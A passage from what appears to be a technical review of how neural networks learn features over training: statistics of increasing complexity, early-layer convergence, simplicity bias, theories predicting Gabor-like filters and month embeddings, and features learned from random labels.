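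Whether a target counts as simple depends on where the inputs lie. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) found that classifiers start out essentially linear and become more complex as training continues, but it did not establish which measure of complexity is right.

### Means and covariances before finer statistics

Another way to describe the order is by which statistics of its inputs a network uses. The simplest are the average value of each pixel and the covariances between pairs of pixels. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels. Suppose three pixels each take the value +1 or −1 at random, but their product is always +1. Every average is zero and every pair is uncorrelated, just as if the pixels were independent, so the pattern shows up only in a statistic that involves all three.

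Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, tested the order of learning with synthetic copies of CIFAR-10. For the crudest copy, they drew images from one Gaussian per class, with the same means and covariances as the real images but no higher-order structure. A second copy came from image generators trained on each class, and a third, more realistic one from a diffusion model. They trained a ResNet18 on the real data and on each copy, from the same starting weights each time, and measured its accuracy on real test images.

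| Training images | Steps during which accuracy matched training on real images |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, matching means and covariances | about 50 |
| Image generators, one per class | about 1,000 |
| Diffusion model | about 2,000 |

The network therefore gained nothing in its first 50 steps from structure in the photographs beyond means and covariances. At 128 images per step, it had seen about an eighth of the training set. The same pattern appeared in a vision transformer, which has no convolutions, and in a ResNet18 pre-trained on ImageNet. The pre-trained network is an important control because random starting weights might themselves have hidden the higher-order statistics.

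Refinetti and colleagues followed the process mathematically in a single unit that separates two classes. Its weights first align with the difference between the class averages, then adjust for the covariances, and finally respond to fourth-order statistics. Suppose the classes differ by the same amount in two uncorrelated measurements, but the second has four times the variance. Using only the averages gives weights in the ratio 1:1, while including the covariances changes the ratio to 4:1 in favour of the less variable measurement. The boundary between the classes is a straight line throughout, so a network can use increasingly complex statistics without computing a more complex kind of function.

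The two realistic copies do not isolate particular orders of statistics, because no distribution has, say, exactly the right third-order statistics and none of higher order. Another limitation is that Refinetti and colleagues tested deep networks only on CIFAR-10.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on synthetic ones throughout training. This shows more directly what an ordinary network responds to. In one test, they altered the images of one class to have the mean and covariance of another. A network that ignored the change would almost never choose the second class, but after about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of the altered CIFAR-10 images to that class.

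In another test, they generated images that matched a class in its low-order statistics but were otherwise as random as possible. The CIFAR-10 versions look nothing like aeroplanes or cats, yet networks early in training often classified them correctly. Accuracy peaked earlier, and at a lower level, for images that matched only the statistics of individual pixels than for those that also matched the covariances between pixels. Accuracy then fell, often to below chance. As the networks learned higher-order statistics, they largely stopped relying on the low-order ones.

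### Word frequencies before context

The same idea applies to text. One can represent each position in a text by a list with one entry per vocabulary token, which is 1 for the token that occurs there and 0 for all others. The product of two entries from neighbouring positions is 1 only when both tokens occur, so its average is the frequency of that pair. Belrose and colleagues proved more generally that the frequencies of sequences of n tokens correspond to nth-order statistics.

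Belrose and colleagues then generated text that matched only the frequencies of single tokens, or only those of pairs, and tested the Pythia language models on it at many points in training. The loss on these texts reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, first for single tokens and then for pairs. It rose until about step 1,000 and then fell again in the larger models. They attribute the second fall to in-context learning, meaning that the models could by then infer the statistics of the artificial text from earlier tokens.

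Networks that go through the same early stage can still end up making different predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) also describes an early stage in which models match word frequencies and mostly ignore context. It found that models trained from different random seeds can later become less alike, even while each gets better at predicting text. At the end of training, their predictions agreed well on frequent words and function words, but on other tokens they could agree less than before training.

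### How the data change the timing

Photographs contain information that covariances miss, most importantly the positions of edges. An image can be written as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). If shifting the images doesn't change their statistics, the amplitudes determine the covariances and the phases contain everything else. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, trained a small network to distinguish patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested it on patches whose phases they had swapped between the two classes. At first the swap made little difference, so the network was using only amplitudes. Its accuracy on the swapped patches fell later, once it had begun to use phases.

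Ricci and colleagues proved that phases can be very slow to learn. If all N pixels are uncorrelated and equally variable, a single unit that sees a new example at each step needs more than about N³ steps to detect a signal that only the phases carry. For a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, N³ is about 17 million. In natural images, however, low frequencies are much stronger than high ones, following a power law. With such inputs, the number of steps needed can grow just slightly faster than N, even when the amplitudes are the same in both classes. How slowly a network learns higher-order statistics therefore depends partly on the images.

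### Do early layers settle first?

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) compared each layer during training with its final state. The method keeps the directions that account for 99% of the variation in a layer's activity, finds the combinations of directions that correlate best between the two versions, and averages the correlations. In a convolutional network and a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, layers nearer the input reached their final representations earlier, though the very top layers were an exception to this order.

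Part of this order may come from comparing layers by their activity. A later layer receives its input from the earlier ones, so its activity can keep changing even when its own weights have stopped changing.

The finding suggested a way to save computation, which Raghu and colleagues called freeze training. In a ten-layer network, freeze training stops updating the first layer after a tenth of the training time, the second after two tenths, and so on. The layers train for 55% of the time on average, so if they all need the same amount of computation, this saves 45% of the work of calculating gradients and updates. The total saving is smaller because the images still have to pass through every layer. Freezing also seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

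Later studies of language models partly support the pattern. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that the earliest layers of Pythia models change very little after an initial phase and that the middle layers change most. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) cites a study that used CKA to replicate Raghu and colleagues' result in Pythia. By the paper's own similarity measure, though, only the first two layers stabilised before the end of training, and they did so only in the last third.

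There is no agreed explanation for why early layers converge faster. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) cites evidence that the loss varies more smoothly with their weights. This contradicts the older belief that early layers learn slowly because gradients shrink on the way back from the output. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) points out that early layers may stop changing because they have reached a good state or because they no longer receive a useful gradient. The success of freezing early layers is consistent with both, since freezing a layer that has stopped receiving gradients would also do no harm.

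The order can also reverse. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tracked the information each layer carries and found that the lower layers changed first, but the top layers were the first to discard information later in training. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) found that attention in the upper layers of GPT-style models can become sharply focused while the lower layers are still forming the features it depends on. The paper describes this as a fault that harms training, so a bottom-up order may be a result of good training rather than a property of all networks.

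### More data, different features

The feature a network finally relies on can change with the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as a learner that looks for the shortest description of its training labels. With N examples, the length in bits is

cost of describing the rule + N × average cost of each label, given the rule

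Suppose a rule based on colour takes 200 bits to describe and leaves 0.6 bits per label to encode, while a rule based on shape takes 2,200 bits and leaves 0.2. The shape rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.4 bits per example, so it gives the shorter total description once there are more than 5,000 examples.

To test this, they trained networks to sort handwritten digits into small and large numbers. Each image also had a colour that was easy to learn but less reliable, and a watermark that was highly predictive but required memorising many patterns. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to digit shape in one set of experiments, and from digit shape to watermarks in another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all the variations. More data therefore helped at first, because networks stopped relying on the unreliable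 colour, but could later do harm, because they came to rely on watermarks that would be useless in a new setting.

The prediction relies partly on how networks themselves learn, because Marty and colleagues estimated the complexity of each rule by training networks on that feature alone and adding up the extra errors they made before learning it. A "simple" feature is therefore one that the network learns from few examples. The theory predicts well how networks trade such features off against each other, but it does not explain why colour is easier to learn than shape. It also assumes that a network uses one feature at a time, whereas the real networks switched gradually.

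The strength of simplicity bias that works best also differs between tasks. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP models, which learn to match images with text. They made the units of a ResNet-50 CLIP model smoother by lowering a parameter β from its usual value of 1, then trained the models further on each task. They measured the bias as the ratio of the model's sensitivity to low and high image frequencies.

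| β | Low/high sensitivity | CIFAR-10 and two variants, accuracy | Wildlife photos, F1 score | CIFAR-10 under attack, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.59 | 90.7% | 34.9 | 41.2% |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 91.0% | 36.6 | 40.7% |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 91.8% | 36.5 | 28.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 92.1% | not reported | 26.6% |

The F1 score combines missed and mistaken identifications. The attack, a standard one called PGD, makes small changes to the pixels to cause errors. A stronger bias helped with the small CIFAR-10 pictures, a milder one was best for the more detailed wildlife photographs, and any strengthening reduced resistance to the attack. A vision transformer already had a stronger bias, and it did best on the wildlife photographs when Chang and colleagues weakened that bias. Most of these gains are small, and the study measures the strength of the bias rather than the order of learning. During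 further training on CIFAR-10, however, sensitivity to middle frequencies first fell and then rose, so even a pre-trained network does not simply move from low frequencies to high.

### What checkpoints add

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue that a finished model is only a snapshot of a process, and that explaining its behaviour means explaining how that behaviour developed. Suppose, for example, that someone tested only the finished image networks from Belrose and colleagues' experiments, and no checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). They would find that the networks score at or below chance on images that match a class in its means and covariances, and might wrongly conclude that these statistics played no part in learning.

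Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that checkpoints, the partly trained versions of a language model, predict what it will finally memorise better than smaller, fully trained models do. If a developer can see an unwanted feature forming, they can still change the data.

However, observing the order in which a network learns does not prove that the order causes the outcome, because the data may determine both. To separate the effect of the order from that of the data, researchers have to change the training. In one such experiment described by Biderman and colleagues, language models trained on text of varying grammatical complexity learned either hierarchical rules or surface shortcuts, depending on the mix.

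## Can a theory predict the early-layer features?

Several theories predict the general form of early features in simplified settings. Theorists can derive striped or edge-like filters from the statistics of photographs, and how a language model arranges the months of the year from the statistics of text. None of these theories predicts the full set of first-layer filters in a standard image network from its data, architecture and training settings. The theories differ mainly in their starting points, which range from unlabelled image patches to the trained network itself.

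### Filters from image patches alone

Gabor-like filters can be learned without a deep network. *Gaussian-binary restricted Boltzmann machines for modeling natural image statistics* describes two earlier methods that learn such filters from photographs. Olshausen and Field used sparse coding, which represents each image patch as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. Bell and Sejnowski got similar filters with independent component analysis (ICA).

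ICA looks for weights w that make the output s = w·x as far from Gaussian as possible across many patches x. One measure of this is the excess kurtosis. For an output with mean 0 and variance 1, it is

excess kurtosis = average of s⁴ − 3

which is zero for a Gaussian. Suppose s is 0 for 90% of patches, √10 for 5% and −√10 for 5%. Its variance is 1, but the average of s⁴ is 10, so its excess kurtosis is 7. An edge detector behaves much like this on photographs. Most patches have no edge at the right place and angle, and the few that do produce a large output.

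Before running ICA, researchers whiten the patches, which means transforming them so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This removes all the information in the covariances, so ICA has to rely on higher-order statistics. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses only the covariances to find the directions of greatest variance. On photographs, these directions are stripes that fill the whole patch, because the covariance of two pixels depends mainly on the distance and direction between them, and the eigenvectors of such a covariance matrix are approximately waves. Covariances can therefore explain the stripes in a Gabor filter, but not the way they fade towards the border.

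The result does not depend on one algorithm. *Gaussian-binary restricted Boltzmann machines* reports similar filters from a simple probabilistic network trained on whitened 14-by-14-pixel patches. One can also repeat the procedure to predict a second layer. Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer (2005), in *Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling of spatial frequency channels*, applied ICA to the outputs of simulated visual cortex cells. The new features combined signals from several frequency bands at the same place and angle, as a detector for sharp edges would. The match with biology is imperfect, however. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* cites work by Ringach that found important differences between ICA filters and the responses of cells in macaques.

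### From ICA to trained networks

Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, compared ICA with deep networks during training. They measured the excess kurtosis of first-layer outputs in three convolutional networks as these learned to classify ImageNet. The kurtosis was near zero at first, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, and then levelled off. In AlexNet, rough Gabor filters appeared during the same rise and became sharper afterwards. These results link the filters to non-Gaussian structure in the images, but they do not explain why training a network to predict labels should produce filters that respond to such structure.

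Ricci and colleagues also calculated how many examples it takes to find a non-Gaussian direction. Their synthetic inputs have d dimensions and are Gaussian in every direction except one, which whitening hides from any method that uses only covariances. The table gives the number of examples each method needs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, both as a function of d and for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels.

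| Method | Examples needed | For d = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | d | 256 |
| Stochastic gradient descent on a smoothed loss | d² | 66,000 |
| Ordinary stochastic gradient descent | d³ | 17 million |
| FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm | d⁴ | 4.3 billion |

The search is slow because the loss is almost flat at the start. A random direction has an overlap of about 1/√d with the hidden one, which is 1/16 for d = 256. For small overlaps, the loss changes only with the fourth power of the overlap, or about 0.000015 here, so random variation in the data easily masks the change. Smoothing averages the loss over directions far from the current one, which gives a clearer signal. No known efficient method needs fewer than about d² examples. Smoothing reaches this limit only if the measure of non-Gaussianity suits the data, as excess kurtosis does here.

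Photographs were easier for FastICA than the synthetic data. On ImageNet patches, it made no progress with 2d examples but found a non-Gaussian direction with 2d², far fewer than d⁴. Ricci and colleagues think the strong non-Gaussianity of photographs compensates for the algorithm's inefficiency.

### The neural feature ansatz

An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed one that links a layer's weights to the inputs that most affect the network's output. A version of the work appeared in *Science* in 2024. For the first layer, the formula is

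W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ G^α, where G = (1/n) Σₚ ∇f(xₚ) ∇f(xₚ)ᵀ

W₁ has a row for each hidden unit and a column for each input. The Gram matrix W₁ᵀW₁ shows how the layer weights its inputs, and each diagonal entry is the sum of the squared weights on one input. G is the average gradient outer product, and each of its diagonal entries is the average squared derivative of the output f with respect to one input. The original proposal set the power α to 1, but later work allows other values.

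The power α depends on the network's depth, as a chain of single units shows. Suppose a linear network computes f(x) = 4x₁ with two layers, each with a weight of 2. The first layer's squared weight is 4 and the squared gradient is 16, so α must be 1/2. With four layers, each weight is √2, so the squared weight is 2 and α must be 1/4. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) proved in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that α = 1/L for linear networks with L layers. Their proof assumes infinitely small training steps and starting weights that are balanced between neighbouring layers. With weight decay, the formula also becomes accurate over time when the starting weights are unbalanced.

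The evidence from nonlinear networks is strong. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on photographs of faces, and the first layer's two matrices had correlations of 0.970 to 0.998 in four tasks. Across 121 tabular tasks, the median correlation was above 0.85. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) adapted the formula to convolutional layers by taking gradients with respect to small patches. The correlation was above 0.9 in every layer of AlexNet and VGG13 after training on ImageNet.

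The matrices can also show what a network relies on. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network that detected lipstick in photographs with 90.79% accuracy, but both matrices emphasised the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with one person's reduced accuracy by only 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.22.

However, we can calculate G only after training the network. The ansatz relates a trained network's function to its weights, so by itself it doesn't predict features from data. If two networks learned to rely on different pixels, the ansatz could fit both equally well, and we couldn't have used it to predict which pixels either network would rely on. Simon and colleagues class the ansatz as an empirical law, alongside the laws that relate a model's performance to its size.

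### Using the formula without a network

Radhakrishnan and colleagues turn the ansatz into a learning procedure, which they call a Recursive Feature Machine, by replacing the network with a kernel method. It fits a kernel predictor to the data, calculates G for that predictor, uses G to give more weight to the inputs that matter, and fits the predictor again. After several rounds, it has learned features without hidden layers or backpropagation.

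Beaglehole and colleagues applied this procedure to image patches. On CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, it produced edge detectors similar to those in the first layers of convolutional networks. This is better evidence that the features can be predicted, because the calculation starts from labelled images instead of a trained network. The procedure still assumes that the predictor compares images patch by patch, as a convolutional network does.

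Some theory explains why the relation should hold. Beaglehole and colleagues proved it for a single step of gradient descent from zero weights, under certain conditions on the rest of the network. *Feature Learning as Alignment* (Beaglehole et al., 2024) uses simple statistics of the inputs and labels to predict how the weights and gradients align early in training.

The formula can also fail. Tansley and colleagues consider the function max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), with inputs spread equally over the four quadrants of the plane. The natural ReLU network for it has two hidden units, one for each input, so its Gram matrix is

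[1 0; 0 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Both inputs affect the output in one quadrant, only one does in each of two others, and neither does in the last, so

G = ¼ [2 1; 1 2]

The eigenvalues of G are 3/4 and 1/4. No positive power makes them equal, so G^α is never proportional to the Gram matrix. The error is modest, since the cosine similarity between the two matrices is 0.89 when α = 1. Wider networks can compute the same function with weights that satisfy the formula.

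*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) constructs a much worse failure. The target function is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and almost every input is (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, only x₁ and x₂ affect the output, so they dominate G. But the network must also fit the rare inputs, and x₃x₄ has a much larger coefficient, so most of the weight goes to x₃ and x₄. The cosine similarity between G and the Gram matrix was below 0.068.

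They propose a different formula that must hold when training with weight decay has converged. At that point, the pull of the loss on the weights exactly cancels the pull of the decay. Multiplying this condition by W₁ᵀ gives

W₁ᵀW₁ = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ gᵢ xᵢᵀ

where λ is the strength of the decay and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the input. The cosine similarity was 0.994 in the case where the ansatz failed. The new formula also shows why the ansatz usually works. For a common class of kernels, both formulas are sums over pairs of training examples and differ only in how they measure the similarity of each pair. But the new formula matches the weights poorly for most of training, and it too requires a trained network.

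### Neural Low-Degree Filtering

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose a procedure that goes directly from labelled data to the features of each layer. They call it Neural LoFi. "Low-degree" means that it looks only for linear and quadratic relations between the current representation and the label. It works as follows:

1. Let z be the current representation of an input, which is the raw input at the start. Subtract the average label from every label y.
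2. Calculate the linear term u = average of y z, and the label-weighted moment matrix C = average of y z zᵀ.
3. Keep the direction of u and the k eigenvectors of C whose eigenvalues are furthest from zero, whether positive or negative. Project z onto these directions to get a short list of features g.
4. Pass g through p nonlinear units with random weights R. The new representation is σ(Rg)/√p, where σ is the operation that each unit applies.
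5. Return to step 2 for the next layer. After the last one, fit a linear predictor to the labels.

For any direction v of length 1,

vᵀCv = average of y (v·z)²

An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue is therefore a direction whose squared output is strongly related to the label. With two equally common classes labelled +1 and −1, C is half the difference between the classes' averages of z zᵀ. The first layer then uses only each class's mean and covariance, which are also the statistics that ordinary networks use first.

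Suppose the inputs are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label is y = x₁² − x₂². The linear term is zero because y stays the same when any input changes sign. The first diagonal entry of C is

average of (x₁² − x₂²) x₁² = 3 − 1 = 2

since the average of x₁⁴ is 3 and that of x₁²x₂² is 1. The second diagonal entry is 1 − 3 = −2, and every other entry is zero. With k = 2, the procedure keeps x₁ and x₂ and discards all the other inputs, however many there are. The random units then compute nonlinear functions of just these two variables, and the final predictor can combine them to approximate y.

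Now suppose y = x₁x₂x₃. The linear term averages the product of y and one input, and each entry of C averages the product of y and two inputs. At least one variable always appears an odd number of times, so every average is zero. The procedure therefore cannot identify x₁, x₂ and x₃, even with unlimited data, and with limited data its selection depends only on noise. Third-order statistics would reveal the three inputs, but they can be much harder to compute with. Dandi and colleagues note that gradient descent can overcome some obstacles of this kind by reusing the same data.

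### Why gradient descent might behave this way

Dandi and colleagues derive the procedure from gradient descent with extremely small starting weights. They assume that the first layer starts with small weights, that each later layer starts with much smaller weights than the one before, and that the layers train one at a time. Early in training, one step then changes the weights w of a unit by approximately

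η (c₀ u + c₁ C w)

where η is the step size, and c₀ and c₁ are random numbers that differ between units. The second term makes the part of w along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ grow roughly as e^(c₁λt), where t is the training time in suitable units. When c₁t = 3, a direction with λ = 2 has grown about 400-fold, but one with λ = 0.5 only 4.5-fold. Because c₁ is negative for some units, directions with large negative eigenvalues grow too.

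Engineers normally start all layers at comparable scales and train them together, so the derivation does not cover ordinary training. Dandi and colleagues hypothesise that this simplified process is a useful stand-in for the real one. Theories of rich training often assume small starting weights. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) uses this assumption to describe two-layer networks in which the loss stays level while units slowly turn towards useful directions, then drops sharply as those units grow.

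Neural LoFi also predicts how much data a feature needs. The relation between a feature and the label has to stand out from the random variation in C, which is at most about

r √(D/n)

where n is the number of examples, D is the effective number of directions still competing, and r is the typical scale of their outputs. If r = 1 and D = 100, a relation of strength 0.1 becomes comparable to the noise at about 10,000 examples, and one of strength 0.05 at about 40,000. Dandi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, with the ten classes grouped into animals and vehicles. They compared eigenvectors calculated from small samples with those calculated from 60,000 images, and the two became similar close to the predicted sample sizes.

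Using several layers can reduce the data needed. In one synthetic task, the label depends on a quadratic function of about √d hidden variables, each of which is quadratic in the d inputs. A method with a fixed kernel needs about d⁴ examples to do better than guessing. Neural LoFi needs about d^2.5, because it first finds the hidden variables and then their quadratic combination. For d = 100, this is 100,000 examples instead of 100 million. Dandi and colleagues argue that a Recursive Feature Machine would also need about d⁴ examples, because with fewer, its first predictor would be too poor to show which features matter.

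### What Neural LoFi finds in images

On the animals-and-vehicles task, Neural LoFi classified new images better than both a linear method and networks with random features. It matched or beat gradient descent when data were scarce or training was short, but gradient descent did better with longer training and more data.

Dandi and colleagues also compared the features themselves. When they trained a four-layer network one layer at a time, each layer moved towards the features that Neural LoFi had selected for it. When they trained all the layers together, these clean steps disappeared. The results support the theory as a description of early, layer-by-layer training, but give it weaker support as a description of how engineers train networks in practice.

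For convolutional layers, C was averaged over all positions in the image. The leading first-layer filter responded to colour, and the next ones to local contrast and edges. In deeper layers, the same-numbered feature changed from a general edge detector into one that responded only to more structured patterns. All these features were obtained by calculating eigenvectors, without backpropagation.

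The small edge-like filters do not establish that the method would produce the localised Gabor filters found in AlexNet. For two classes, the first layer compares covariances, which in photographs depend mainly on the separation between pixels. On large patches, the eigenvectors should therefore be close to waves that fill the patch, as in PCA. In a filter only a few pixels wide, a single cycle of a wave looks like an edge detector.

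### Sinusoids from contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network on unlabelled images to give similar representations to an image and an altered version of it, such as a cropped or recoloured copy, and different representations to different images. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) calculates the best filters for a network with one convolutional layer. The network squares each filter's output, averages the squares over all positions in the image, and combines the averages linearly.

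They assume that the statistics of the images are the same at every position. In large images of this kind, the strengths of the waves that make up each image are nearly independent of one another, and shifting an image does not change them. If |x_k|² is the squared strength of wave k in an image and g(k) is its average over all images, an ideal representation is

y_k = |x_k|² / g(k)

followed by an overall rescaling. It stays the same when the image shifts, and dividing by g(k) gives every output the same variance, which spreads different images as widely as possible. A network can compute it with filters that are pure sinusoids.

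For the simplest alterations, any choice of frequencies below the blurring limit works equally well. Adding noise makes some frequencies better than others. The network then has to divide a fixed amount of sensitivity among them, and Torralba and Weiss calculate the best division by repeatedly giving a little more to whichever frequency has the lowest value of

λ_k − ε/(P_k + ε) − (ε/(P_k + ε))²

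P_k is the sensitivity that frequency k already has. λ_k measures how much the alterations disturb that frequency relative to how much it varies between images, and ε depends on the settings of the loss. If three frequencies have λ values of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.5, and ε = 0.1, the first ends up with about 79% of the sensitivity, the second with 21% and the third with none. In photographs, the middle frequencies end up with the most sensitivity, because equalising the variances favours weak frequencies but robustness to noise favours strong ones.

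The predictions held in experiments with 256 filters of 11 by 11 pixels. Networks trained on photographs, random noise or overlapping artificial shapes all learned sinusoids when the alteration was a simple crop. On colour images, each filter responded to only one of three colour combinations: grey, red against green, or blue against yellow. As the theory predicts, training on artificial images helped most with recognising CIFAR-10 pictures when the two sets of images had similar average strengths at each frequency.

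There were two exceptions. The network learned symmetric filters when training mirrored the images horizontally. The filters became much more localised when training used the alterations that the best contrastive systems use, including crops of varying size and shape. Torralba and Weiss suggest that localised filters are less affected by these alterations, but their theorems do not cover this case. The theory therefore explains well why early filters are striped, but not why they are localised.

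### Months, years and maps in language models

The same mathematics applies to words. A word embedding represents each word by a list of numbers, which simple models learn from how often words occur near one another. If P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities, the relevant quantity is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

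It is positive when the two words occur together more often than they would by chance. The embeddings consist of the leading eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue's magnitude.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. The eigenvectors are then waves, as with pixels in photographs. For example, suppose M is 1 between each season and itself, 0.5 between neighbouring seasons and 0.2 between opposite ones. Apart from the pattern in which all four seasons have the same value, the strongest patterns are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with eigenvalue 0.8. Using these two patterns as coordinates puts the seasons evenly around a circle in calendar order. The remaining pattern, which alternates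 between 1 and −1, has an eigenvalue of only 0.2.

Karkada and colleagues proved that months form a closed loop and historical years form an open curve, with ripples from weaker, faster waves. The theory also explains why a weighted sum of the coordinates can recover a year or a place's latitude. The predictions matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models. For the 48 contiguous US states, the strongest patterns varied slowly across the map, as predicted.

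When Karkada and colleagues removed from the Wikipedia statistics all information about which months occur together, the embeddings of the months still formed a circle. Other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are also seasonal and occur more often with some months than others. In the theory, the leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing the few entries that link pairs of months hardly affects the result. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the words for the numbers one to seventeen were not.

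The proofs cover only word embeddings, but a language model can also use context, for instance to tell the month of May from the verb "may". When the context makes the meaning clear, the circle of months becomes more regular from layer to layer. The theory doesn't explain this, or how early layers join pieces of words.

### How much comes from data, architecture and training

Simon and colleagues divide a deep learning system into its data, architecture, task and learning rule. The theories differ widely in how much weight they give each part in explaining early features.

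| Theory | Data | Architecture | Task and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | Higher-order statistics of patches | Only the patch size | A search for non-Gaussian outputs |
| Neural feature ansatz | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated |
| Neural LoFi | Means and covariances of each class, in the first layer | Number of layers, size and sharing of filters | Labels and tiny starting weights |
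| Torralba and Weiss | Average strength of each frequency | One convolutional layer, averaged over positions | Contrastive loss and choice of alterations |
| Karkada and colleagues | Frequencies of word pairs | Only the size of the embedding | Learning from word pairs |

The data seem to matter most for the stripes and the circle of months, because quite different methods find them in the same statistics. Meaningful labels are not essential for the stripes, which fits Guth and Ménard's finding that networks learn nearly the same spatial patterns from random labels as from real ones. Neural LoFi is also compatible with this finding. With random labels, C averages to zero, but the remaining noise is largest in the directions where the inputs vary most, so the procedure would still favour particular patterns.

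The image theories understate the architecture's influence because they assume small patches from the start. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a fully connected network to detect glasses, and its largest first-layer weights were on pixels in the shape of a pair of glasses. When Beaglehole and colleagues applied essentially the same formula to patches in convolutional networks, it picked out edges. Averaging over positions can also override the data. Torralba and Weiss still found sinusoids when they trained on centred faces, even though the statistics of those images vary with position.

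The role of training is the least certain. Torralba and Weiss found that several sets of filters can be equally good and that gradient descent influences which one the network learns. Neural LoFi describes the effect of training most precisely, but only for starting weights that engineers do not use. The theories also only partly explain why Gabor filters are localised. ICA learns localised filters from photographs, but Ricci and colleagues say that nobody has yet built a satisfactory model of synthetic data from which an algorithm can learn localised, oriented filters.

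## Do early-layer features show that a network will generalise?

Early-layer features alone do not show that a network will generalise. Networks that memorise random labels learn early features much like those of networks that generalise, and some networks generalise well with untrained filters. Early features still influence what the later layers can easily learn, so they are part of a network's inductive bias.

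Networks trained on photographs nearly always have edge and colour detectors, and they nearly always generalise. This correlation doesn't establish that the detectors reveal the bias that makes the networks generalise, because the networks have many other things in common, including convolutions, similar optimisers and correctly labelled data. To test the link, researchers need networks that either have these detectors or generalise, but not both.

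### Features learned from random labels

Networks trained on random labels do no better than chance on new images, yet Guth and Ménard found nearly the same spatial patterns in their filters as in those of networks trained on true labels. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved a theorem that helps to explain this in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*. They assume that the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, the labels are random, and the starting weights have no preferred direction. They then calculate the covariance of the first-layer weights over all units and many training runs, and show that the principal components of the inputs are also principal components of the weights, however long training lasts.

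The proof uses symmetry. Suppose there are two uncorrelated inputs, x₁ with variance 4 and x₂ with variance 1:

1. Reversing the sign of x₁ in every training example gives a dataset as probable as the original, because the Gaussian is symmetric and the labels do not depend on the inputs.
2. Reversing the first weight of every unit gives starting weights as probable as the original ones.
3. If we do both, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ stays the same for every unit and every example. The later layers receive the same numbers, so training takes the same course, except that the first weights have the opposite sign throughout.
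4. The final weights (w₁, w₂) and (−w₁, w₂) are therefore equally probable, so the average of w₁w₂ is zero. The covariance of the weights has the same axes as that of the inputs.

The first step fails with real labels because reversing an input would usually change the correct answer. The theorem holds for any number of random classes and any later layers, with or without momentum or weight decay. It does not cover a penalty on the absolute values of the first-layer weights, because that penalty depends on the choice of coordinates.

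The theorem determines the directions but not how much the weights vary along each of them. Maennel and colleagues measured this and found that as the spread of the data along a component grew, the spread of the weights first increased, then decreased. They suggest that components with more variance produce larger gradients, but that training holds back the very largest ones because they would drown out the rest of the signal. They have no formal argument for this.

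The first-layer filters of a small convolutional network stayed closely aligned with the principal components of CIFAR-10 patches throughout training, with both real and random labels, even though photographs are not Gaussian and neighbouring patches overlap. Maennel and colleagues argue that this happens because a patch of 3 by 3 pixels contains almost no information about the label, so even real labels are nearly random relative to the first layer's input. If they are right, first-layer statistics should reveal little about whether the labels followed a rule.

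The alignment is hard to see in individual filters, so Maennel and colleagues combined the filters of 70 networks to show it. Neither the alignment nor PCA can explain why Gabor filters fade towards their borders.

### Faster training, but not always better predictions

To test whether these features are useful, Maennel and colleagues trained a VGG16 network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then trained it further on 25,000 different images. In one setting, it learned the second set faster than a new network did, whether the new labels were real or random. Memorising labels makes the weights grow, which can change the speed of later training, but the network still learned faster when they scaled each layer's weights back to their original size before the second round of training.

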